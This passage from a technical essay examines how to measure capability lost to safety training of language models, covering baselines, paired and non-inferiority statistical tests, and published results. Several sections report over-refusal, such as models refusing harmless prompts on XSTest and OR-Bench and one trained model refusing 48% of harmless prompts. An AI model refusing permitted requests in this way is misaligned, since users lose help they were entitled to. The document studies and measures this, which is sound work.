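Giving every model the same practice before the test takes compute and suitable data, and it changes the model being tested. The extra fine-tuning may also weaken the safety training, so the score measures the ability that remains in the model rather than the performance of the assistant that users will get. Evaluators should report it alongside the ordinary score. If a two-point loss disappears after practice, safety training probably made the skill harder to bring out without removing it.

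*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a method that needs much less data. The researchers trained each model on one example from a benchmark and then applied reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. Afterwards, models ranked more consistently across GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test. This is useful for comparing models, but the scores are a poor guide to performance on new questions, because the final test used the same questions as the reinforcement learning.

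### Equal safety

When a developer compares the costs of two safety methods, both should reach about the same level of safety. Otherwise the method that changes the model least will usually seem to have the lowest cost.

For example, Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that safety training Llama 3.1 with DPO lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 67.28 to 41.22. Mixing in the general examples kept the score at 64.51, reducing the loss from 26 points to less than 3. But DPO on the safety data alone raised the StrongReject score from 56.59 to 97.66, while DPO on the mixture raised it only to 57.28. By this measure, the mixture preserved capability largely because it left the model almost as unsafe as before.

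For a fair comparison, the developer can adjust the strength of each method until both reach the same safety score. A method that never reaches that score can't be compared this way, however small its capability loss.

### Errors from computer security

Computer security researchers have long faced a similar problem, since most defenses slow a computer down. *SoK* (van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 papers on such defenses from leading conferences in 2010 and 2015. It checked for 22 kinds of benchmarking error and found an average of five per paper, counting cases where a paper gave too little detail to judge. Only one paper had none, and the overall rate was the same in both years.

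Several of these errors have close equivalents in measuring capability loss. The second column shows how many papers had each error, out of the papers where it could occur.

| Error in security papers | Papers | Equivalent for safety training |
|---|---|---|
| No proper baseline | 12 of 50 | Starting from a model that already has some safety training |
| Unjustified choice of a subset of tests | 28 of 42 | Reporting general knowledge but not instruction following |
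| Unfair treatment of competitors | 4 of 15 | Tuning the new method but not the old one |
| Wrong kind of average | 12 of 29 | Averaging percentage changes from one baseline |
| Same data for tuning and testing | 1 of 5 | Choosing settings by the test scores in the report |
| No test of false alarms or misses | 6 of 19 | Leaving out over-refusal |

The proper baseline for a security defense is usually the original system with its default settings and no defenses. Some papers also gave the baseline part of what the defense required, such as a special compiler setting, which made the overhead look smaller. Using the Instruct models as a baseline likewise understates the total overhead of safety training, because they already include some of it, but they are a proper baseline for measuring the overhead of adding more.

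The choice of tests can hide just as much of the damage. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on the safety data, its MMLU score fell by 1.5 points and its IFEval score by 7. Someone who saw only the MMLU result would think the method did almost no damage. Developers should test the abilities that safety training is most likely to damage, such as following unusual instructions or answering harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

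An average can also mislead when one test dominates it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarize each method by its average percentage change across ten tests, four of safety and six of general ability. For the same Qwen2.5 model, the average gain is 33.9%, but 30 of those 33.9 points come from one safety test, on which the score rose from 16.0 to 64.2.

If the safety-trained model is the baseline instead, the same calculation puts the original model 19.4% ahead, so whichever model is not the baseline comes out ahead. The reversal comes mainly from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the original model's score of 3.33 is more than four times the trained model's 0.79.

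Van der Kouwe and colleagues recommend averaging ratios with the geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios and takes the nth root. By this measure, the safety-trained model comes out 7.5% ahead whichever model is the baseline. But the figure still combines gains in safety with losses in capability, which a developer needs to see separately. Sun, Zhang and colleagues themselves advise readers to treat the individual scores as the main evidence.

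The security researchers found no sign of deliberate cheating. They suspected that authors felt pressure to keep overhead below somewhat arbitrary thresholds, such as 5%. A limit on capability loss would create the same pressure, and choosing a convenient baseline would be one of the easiest ways to stay within the limit.

### Can any baseline be neutral?

One might object that no single model represents "the same model without safety", because every baseline rests on an assumption about what the developer would otherwise have done. A helpful-only model may be a product that nobody would release, and its score depends on how the developer made it. The neutral-data control depends on which data someone chose as neutral.

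This is a good argument against publishing one figure as *the* alignment tax, but the comparisons are not arbitrary, because each baseline suits a particular decision. The helpful-only model is the right one for deciding whether a given amount of safety training is worth its cost, and the neutral-data control helps engineers decide how to reduce that cost. The prompted model is relevant to a developer who might not train for safety at all. The pretrained baseline is reasonable for someone choosing between a pretrained model and a finished assistant, as long as nobody presents the gain as the effect of safety training.

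A developer should therefore report several comparisons but name the main one before seeing the results. For setting a limit on how much capability safety training can remove, the main comparison should normally be with the helpful-only model, tuned and tested with the same effort as the safety-trained one.

Training extra models for comparison can be expensive. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model like Tülu 3 costs less than $400, so a second or third run is affordable. When a preference-training run costs millions of dollars, a developer may prefer to train smaller controls. That is risky, because Bai and colleagues found losses in small models and gains in large ones. Small controls can help find the cause of a loss, but at least one comparison should use models of the size the developer plans to release.

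## Detecting a small loss of capability

A small difference in scores can mislead, even with a good baseline. If a helpful-only model scores 80% on a test and its safety-trained counterpart scores 79%, the one-point difference might come from chance, a few refusals or a real loss of skill. Telling these apart usually takes more questions than one benchmark contains, and a closer look at the answers.

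### Lost, hidden and refused ability

Suppose a test question asks for the odds of rolling a double in a board game about bank robbers. The safety-trained model might get the odds wrong because it has become worse at arithmetic. It might calculate them correctly but write them in a form that the grading software doesn't recognize. Or it might refuse to answer because the question mentions robbers. The benchmark records a wrong answer in all three cases, although the model may still be able to do the arithmetic in the last two.

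Refusals are the easiest to separate. The developer labels every answer as right, wrong or refused, then checks how many of the refused questions the baseline answered correctly. Suppose the baseline gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, while the safety-trained model gets 780 right and refuses 25. If the baseline was right on 18 of those 25, refusals account for 18 of the 20 lost correct answers, and the other 2 need another explanation.

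Comparing each model's accuracy on only the questions it answered would hide the loss, because the safety-trained model got 780 of 975 right, which is 80%, the same as the baseline. Refusals can also be hard to label, because some answers are evasive without clearly refusing. And the baseline's correct answers to the refused questions don't prove that the safety-trained model would have answered them correctly.

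The grading software needs checking too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one test, but safety training can change how a model phrases its answers, which could cause the same problem. A developer should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before concluding that the model has lost ability.

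Solved examples in the prompt can bring out an ability that the model does not show by default. If the gap closes when both models get the same examples, the safety-trained model probably still had the ability, although the examples may have taught it a method. If the gap stays open, the developer may just have picked unhelpful examples.

A stronger version of the same test is to retrain both models briefly on the task, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did more extensively. If the safety-trained model catches up after a few examples, it probably kept most of the skill. However, too much retraining may teach the model the skill afresh, and too little, or a poor learning rate, may fail to reveal a skill it still has. Giving the same retraining to a model that never had the skill helps distinguish these cases. If that model improves just as quickly, the retraining is teaching the skill. Both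 methods are better at showing that an ability survived than at showing that it is gone.

The headline capability loss should include all of these cases, because the user gets no usable answer in any of them. Engineers can use the breakdown by case to repair the loss.

### Why one benchmark rarely settles a one-point claim

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary from one sample to another. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 80%, that is 1.26 percentage points.

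For the difference between two models, the simplest method combines their standard errors:

SE = √(1.26² + 1.26²) = 1.79 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to either side. A measured loss of one point is therefore compatible with anything from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.5. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 12,300 questions.

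The interval is wider still if questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, because one misreading of the passage may lead to wrong answers on all of them. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Many published comparisons include no estimate of uncertainty at all. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

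### Pairing the answers

The simple method ignores that both models usually answer the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between their scores. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the "flips", the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. When the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is √(f/n), where n is the number of questions and f is the share that flip.

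If 10% of answers on a 1,000-question test flip between right and wrong from one model to the other, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1 point with pairing. The 95% interval is then about 2 points either way, instead of 3.5 without pairing. Pairing requires no extra computation, only a record of which questions each model got right.

It also allows a simple exact test. If safety training made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, 55 answers went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, a net loss of one point. A fair coin gives at least 55 heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a loss. With 10,000 questions, 550 flips for the worse and 450 for the better would be the same one-point loss, but chance would produce a loss at least that large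 only about once in a thousand tries.

Developers have to measure the flip rate on their own models. Kübler and colleagues reran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different software or hardware, and tiny rounding differences flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers. Singh found a median flip rate of 12% across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Compression stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Safety training might cause more or fewer flips than compression does.

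Sampling several answers per question lets a small test detect smaller differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against making answers less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being measured.

### Ruling out a loss of more than one point

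An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing was lost and looks for evidence against it. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as some margin, and the developer has to show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the two hypotheses as

H₀: d ≤ −Δ  and  H₁: d > −Δ

where d is the new model's score minus the old model's and Δ is the margin. For a one-point margin, the developer calculates the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors, which is the largest loss that the data leave plausible. If this is below one point, the model passes. A model whose true loss is exactly one point would then pass only 5% of the time.

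The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing when there is no true loss (80% power) is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · f / Δ²

With a flip rate of 10% and a one-point margin, the test needs 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 6,200 questions. At that size the standard error is 0.40 points, so the model passes if its measured loss is below 1 − 1.645 × 0.40 = 0.34 points. An equally good model will exceed that limit by chance about one time in five, so it passes about 80% of the time.

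Singh uses this formula to show that two models differ by less than the margin in either direction. For that purpose, 6,200 questions give a power of only about 60%, and a developer would need about 8,600 to reach 80%. But a higher score after safety training is not a problem, so the one-sided test with 6,200 questions is the right one here.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Without pairing, the test would need almost 20,000. With a two-point margin, it would need only about 1,550. If safety training lowered the score by half a point, the test would need about 25,000 questions to have an 80% chance of proving that the loss was below one point.

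The invented results below show how the two kinds of test can disagree, with 10% of answers flipping in each case.

| Questions | Flips for the worse / better | Measured loss | Largest plausible loss | Evidence of any loss? | Loss below one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 / 45 | 1.0 | 2.6 | No | Undecided |
| 6,200 | 310 / 310 | 0.0 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 25,000 | 1,300 / 1,200 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
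| 25,000 | 1,450 / 1,050 | 1.6 | 1.9 | Yes | No |

The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose one that the model passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points and states that it was chosen after the data came in. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) set its margin of 2 points before any run, but chose that size because it is about two standard errors of a single test. That choice makes the study feasible but doesn't establish whether a two-point loss would matter to anyone. A margin for safety training should be based on the size of loss that users would notice or that the developer would pay to avoid.

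### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A developer with the results in the first row of the table could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a loss of 2.6 points. This result is easier to obtain with a smaller test. Even with identical scores on 1,000 questions, a loss of 1.6 points would remain plausible.

Published comparisons of compressed models show how common the problem is. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Of the 1,707 comparisons, about 70% of those from an older collection and 78% from a newer one were inconclusive, meaning they neither showed a loss nor ruled out a difference of two points. In 145 of the 1,707, including some of the inconclusive ones, the two models had exactly equal scores, but in 128 of those 145 they had got different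 questions right. Nobody seems to have audited claims about safety training in this way, but the same statistical reasoning would apply.

A better report allows three verdicts. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses "equivalent", "meaningfully worse" and "inconclusive", with a 3-point margin fixed in advance. *CoVeR* (2026) reports an inconclusive result from a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. The paper attributes this to the test's lack of power and does not claim that the method was harmless.

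A real loss can also be small enough to accept. Kübler and colleagues flagged a drop of 0.29 points in a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,282 questions. The standard error was 0.14, so the largest plausible loss was about 0.5 points, and the model would have passed a test that allowed a loss of up to one point. The evidence that there was a loss is moderate. Three tests gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and the researchers flagged a model if any p-value fell below 5%.

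### Differences between training runs

These calculations compare two finished models. To find out whether a *training method* reduces capability, the developer also has to repeat the training, because the random seed affects the result. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the scores of models trained to recognize unsafe prompts varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.7 points for one type of model and 2.6 to 3.5 for another. More test items would not have reduced this variation, which was larger than the standard error of 0.9 points from the choice of the 1,709 items.

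With k runs of each version and a standard deviation of s between seeds, the standard error of the difference is at least s · √(2/k). If s is 1.7 points, a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin and 80% power needs roughly 36 runs each of the safety-trained model and the baseline. Few developers could afford that for a large model. General test scores may vary less than these classifiers did. If s were 0.5 points, four or five runs of each version would be enough.

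*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) treats each seed as one observation in its equivalence tests. This makes a false claim of equivalence less likely, but it also lowers the tests' power, so they can fail to detect a true equivalence. A developer about to release one particular model can skip the repeated runs, since users will get that model's loss of capability, not the average across runs. However, the single baseline used for comparison may have turned out better or worse than usual by chance.

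The standard formulas may also miss some noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If that held here, the 6,200 questions needed would rise to between 17,000 and 39,000. As a check, the paper recommends comparing two sets of answers from the same model, since any "loss" between them is noise. When Kübler and colleagues moved the Llama model to a different kind of chip, its score on one reasoning test rose by 0.53 points.

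### Many benchmarks and saturated ones

A developer who tests 20 abilities at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and nothing was lost. The Holm correction limits that chance to 5%. It compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Comparing one model with several baselines creates the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

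If a model must pass a non-inferiority test on every benchmark, adding benchmarks makes a good model more likely to fail but doesn't make a false pass easier. With ten independent benchmarks and 80% power on each, a model that lost no capability would pass them all only 11% of the time. Raising that overall pass rate to 80% would take about 13,400 questions per benchmark instead of 6,200.

Pooling the questions avoids this but can hide a loss that affects only one skill. Kübler and colleagues used benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, which is enough to tell whether the pooled score fell by one point. But a seven-point loss on a benchmark with 500 of those questions, like the loss on IFEval after safety fine-tuning described earlier, would lower the pooled score by only 0.14 points. They therefore add one test based on the benchmark with the clearest drop and another, Fisher's method,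 that combines the p-values from all the benchmarks.

They also suggest saving money by removing questions that rarely flip. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this removed almost half the questions and kept more than 85% of the flips. Doing this to measure the effect of safety training would be risky, because it could remove questions that the baseline always gets right but a more cautious model might refuse.

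Saturated benchmarks can hide a small loss of capability. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish them well. Suppose safety training makes a model fail a tenth of the hard problems it used to solve and none of the easy ones. Its score falls by half a percentage point on a test where the hard problems it used to solve make up 5% of the questions, and by five points on a test where they make up half.

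Non-inferiority is also easier to show on a saturated benchmark. If both models score about 98% and only 2% of answers flip, a test with a one-point margin needs about 1,240 questions instead of 6,200. The result would be precise, but the questions would be too easy to reveal the damage, so the margin should apply to benchmarks that are still difficult for the baseline.

### How over-refusal tests work

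Ordinary benchmarks rarely contain anything a model might mistake for a harmful request. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested safety methods on diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Two methods kept refusals below 1% on average across tests of science, mathematics and coding. On XSTest, one of these methods raised refusals from 12.2% to 20.6%, and the other raised them to 28.3%.

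XSTest consists of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench is a larger set of such prompts, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones. In a typical test, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gave its models 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, covering ten sensitive subjects. Another language model labeled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label.

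A model that never refuses would get a perfect score on such a test, so the developer also needs prompts that the model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) adds 15 of these to its 141 prompts about biological research. That is enough to catch a model that answers everything, but too few to measure a small failure rate. Even if a model refused all 15, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate on similar prompts would be 18%.

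The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score on those 15 prompts, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Exact methods based on counts, like the one used to calculate the 18%, work better.

### Over-refusal rates in 2026

Refusal rates on these sets are much higher than on real traffic because every prompt is a borderline case. If a model refuses 5% of borderline harmless requests, and these make up one in 200 user requests, these refusals affect 0.025% of traffic. The test sets are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but they cannot measure how often users are wrongly refused.

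The rates also vary widely from one set to another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, recorded refusal rates in August 2026 of 0.4–2.8% on XSTest and 15–45% on FalseReject, another set of harmless prompts. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts and a classifier blocked 17.4%. XSTest is now close to saturated for models like these, so a developer who uses only XSTest could miss a rise in over-refusal that a harder set would reveal. Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter need separate counts, as in the OR-Bench figures, because only the model's refusals can result from preference training.

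Anthropic's own tests found that the models themselves very rarely refuse harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, refused 0.04% of harmless requests with detailed context, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a review of its system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model). In July, Anthropic described the rate for Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. In September, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said the model "rarely over-refused benign requests".

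Cybersecurity is one exception. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless coding requests related to cybersecurity than Sonnet 4.6 did. Filters are a separate source of false alarms. Anthropic stated in September that the filters on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. These are the developer's results on its own models, and a word like "rarely" can't be used to check a limit, which requires a rate, the number of prompts and a description of where they came from.

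### A rise of 19 refusals

Rates on real traffic measure what users experience, but they often rest on very few cases. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points with Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in their sample.

The precision of that figure depends on how the refusals arose. If the classifiers only blocked answers that users would otherwise have received, they could only add refusals. In that case refusals certainly rose, and the 95% interval for a count of 19 is about 11 to 30, or 0.23% to 0.59% of conversations. If the model instead wrote new answers for the comparison, some refusals would have appeared and others disappeared by chance. A net rise of 19 could then come from 60 new refusals and 41 that disappeared, and the interval would run from just below zero to about 39.

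A report should therefore give both counts as well as the difference. It also needs a larger sample when refusals are rarer. At the 0.050% rate of Anthropic's newer filter, 5,000 conversations would contain two or three refusals, too few to tell whether a change to the model had doubled the rate.

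## Capability before and after safety training: what studies found

Published capability losses from safety training range from zero to 31 percentage points. The largest comes from teaching a reasoning model to refuse after one stock sentence of thought, and the smallest come from methods designed to protect general skills. Most of the open studies use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Most also start from a model that already refused some harmful requests, so they measure the loss from additional safety training.

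### Results from 2022 and 2023

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on reading, translation, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training recovered much of the loss without making labelers like the answers less, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on reading and translation. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, however, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples.

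Bai and colleagues compared their models with raw pretrained ones and found losses in small models and gains in large ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes the same comparison for a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, pretrained GPT-4 averaged 73.7% and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Here too, a gain from helpfulness training could be offsetting a loss from harmlessness training.

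Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and the best of the remedies they tried was model merging. The simplest form of merging averages the parameters of the model before and after RLHF:

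θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

At α = 0 the result is the old model, and at α = 1 it is the new one. A developer can try several values of α without further training and choose the one with the best balance of reward and test scores. Lin and colleagues also proposed using different values of α for different layers.

None of these early studies isolates the loss from teaching a model to refuse.

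### Reasoning models and the one-sentence refusal

The largest recent loss appears in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, separately on two datasets, each containing 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, making five passes through the data. In SafeChain, each refusal follows long reasoning about the request, while in DirectRefusal the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!"

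The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests of mathematics and science, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
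| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal lowered s1.1's average by 30.9 points, to below the average of the ordinary Qwen model that s1.1 was made from. SafeChain lowered s1.1's average by 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the prompts.

Huang and colleagues give no error bars, but their scores imply 30 AIME problems and 198 GPQA questions, so a single AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points. If the questions are independent samples, the 95% interval for the loss from DirectRefusal is about 23 to 39 points, and the interval for SafeChain runs from a 2-point gain to a 16-point loss. Pairing the answers by question would probably narrow both intervals. The evidence for a loss is strong for DirectRefusal but weak for SafeChain.

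The losses from training on the two datasets differ by 23.8 points, which is a rough estimate of how much of the 30.9-point loss comes from refusals without real reasoning. The estimate is rough because the datasets contain different prompts and the two models ended up at very different levels of safety. The safety comparison also favors DirectRefusal, because its prompts come from BeaverTails, the same collection as the test prompts.

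Short reasoning alone is probably not the cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and others in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. DirectRefusal's examples are both short and highly repetitive, and none has a harmless prompt that requires reasoning. A model trained on them could easily learn to stop reasoning on all prompts, including harmless ones. The simplest check would have been to measure how long the trained model reasoned about the test questions, but Huang and colleagues do not report this. If the model had stopped reasoning, some of the lost ability might return after brief retraining.

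The same training had mixed effects on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, a DeepSeek model and LIMO. DirectRefusal cut the DeepSeek model's GPQA score from 55.6 to 40.4 and LIMO's from 49.5 to 34.8. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, or two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest the drop was small because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain reasoning, so the text was already close to what the smaller one would have written. But the safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

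Training on SafeChain took about 15 minutes on eight GPUs, 47% longer than training on DirectRefusal, because SafeChain's examples are longer. Using the short refusals would therefore save a developer only about five minutes.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning models

Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and warn that their findings might not carry over to reinforcement learning. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested their own reinforcement learning method, SAVeR², which uses GRPO with four separate safety rewards and adds mathematics and coding problems to the training data. They compared it with GRPO that rewards only a safe response, and with fine-tuning on STAR-1, a dataset of reasoned refusals. The table shows how reasoning models of three sizes scored on average across five general tests.

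| Parameters | Before | STAR-1 fine-tuning | GRPO with one safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 43.45 | 44.21 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 61.46 | 61.75 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 68.70 | 72.49 | 73.84 |

Models trained using GRPO with one safety reward lost between 0.9 and 3.8 points, far less than the 31 points above. These models were smaller and were evaluated on different tests, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning for safety doesn't have to severely damage a model's reasoning.

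The paper claims to have eliminated the safety tax, but its results don't establish that. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.49 points, but solving one more AIME problem added 0.67 points to that average, and the model's MMLU score fell from 67.65 to 64.55. The 7-billion-parameter model scored six points lower on LiveCodeBench, a difference of ten problems out of what appear to be 166. That drop has a standard error of about five points, so the test can neither establish a loss nor rule out a serious one. Training in mathematics and coding may also have offset some of the damage.

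Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is by far the largest model in these studies. The only general score they report for it is on MMLU, a test of knowledge, where it fell from 86.63 to 85.29. If they used all of the test's roughly 14,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so this small loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The score does not show whether the model's mathematics and coding changed.

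The safety scores show that the 7-billion-parameter model in the table is the version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. That version refused 48% of the harmless prompts in three over-refusal tests, while the original model refused 5%. Adding these lookalike prompts to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 22%, but the main results don't include general test scores for the model trained with them.

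### Null-space projection

Some methods change the training algorithm to protect general skills. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) modify GRPO to remove the part of each safety update that would change how the model processes a sample of 1,000 general examples. They report that most general scores fell by less than 1%, and a few fell by up to 2.67%.

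In their own results, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a larger loss on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. Its score fell from 96.15% to 93.23%, a drop of 2.92 points with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.3. Its other six scores fell by at most 0.71 points or rose. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, no score fell by more than 0.04 points.

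The researchers describe the margins beside their scores as standard deviations over three runs. But the GSM8K margins almost exactly match the standard error of a single run on the test's 1,319 questions (1.07 points for a score of 81.65%), so they may be a poor measure of how much training runs differ. Llama's GSM8K score rose by about 1 point, but with these margins a loss of up to 1.9 points remains plausible. Some of the examples that the method protects also came from GSM8K, so a good result on it is weaker evidence that skills in general survived.

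The baselines were Instruct models that already refused most harmful requests. Before the experiment, Llama gave harmful answers only 1.4% of the time on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful prompts. SORRY-Bench, a harder set, left more room for improvement, and the new method cut harmful answers on it from 34% to 17%.

Niu and colleagues also trained the same two models with several older methods. The results for Qwen2.5 show how much the outcome depends on the method. DPO-S is DPO using safety labels, Safe RLHF is the constrained version of PPO, and W-DOOR and BFPO are two other published methods.

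| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 94.4 |
| DPO-S | 40.9 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 94.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 38.0 | 75.3 | 44.6 | 57.0 |
| W-DOOR | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 | 76.0 |
| BFPO | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| Null-space projection | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 94.3 |

W-DOOR and null-space projection both made the model much safer, but W-DOOR halved its MATH score while null-space projection left the score unchanged. A developer who had tried only W-DOOR might have concluded that making a model safe requires a large loss of capability. DPO-S reduced capability only slightly because it changed the model little, leaving the rate of harmful answers almost the same.

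The Safe RLHF result looks like a failed training run. The model lost 30 points on MATH and became less safe on most of the tests. On JailbreakBench, its share of harmful answers rose from 3% to 25%. Niu and colleagues used the published scripts for the older methods and may not have tuned those methods for these models as carefully as their own. The gaps in the table therefore probably exaggerate the advantage of null-space projection.

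In a separate comparison, GRPO without the KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general skills, while ordinary GRPO preserved those skills but made the models much less safe. Replacing the penalty with null-space projection makes each training step on Llama about 22% faster than with ordinary GRPO, apparently because the reference model is no longer needed.

### Low-rank updates, merging and gradient projection

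Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, which restricts how the model can change. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 experiments by Mou and others in which safety training with LoRA kept general scores within 1% of the original, while mathematics and coding scores fell more.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues got much worse results with LoRA in some of their experiments. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with fine-tuning followed by DPO, its IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 43.25 if they trained all the parameters and to 16.82 if they used LoRA. With DPO alone, the score was 58.99 with LoRA and 41.22 with all the parameters trained. LoRA therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss, and whether it does better or worse than training all the parameters can depend on the other training stages.

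The LoRA model that scored 16.82 on IFEval also scored 10.27% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. A model that had only lost its scientific knowledge would still score near 25%. This one was probably refusing questions or failing to name an option, especially since it scored 99.93 out of 100 on StrongReject. It may have kept some of its knowledge, but a user would still get no answer.

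Merging, which averages the trained parameters with the original ones, gave a more predictable compromise. Fine-tuning alone raised Llama's StrongReject score by 40.7 points and lowered its IFEval score by 10.2. Merging reduced the IFEval loss to 3.3 points but halved the safety gain.

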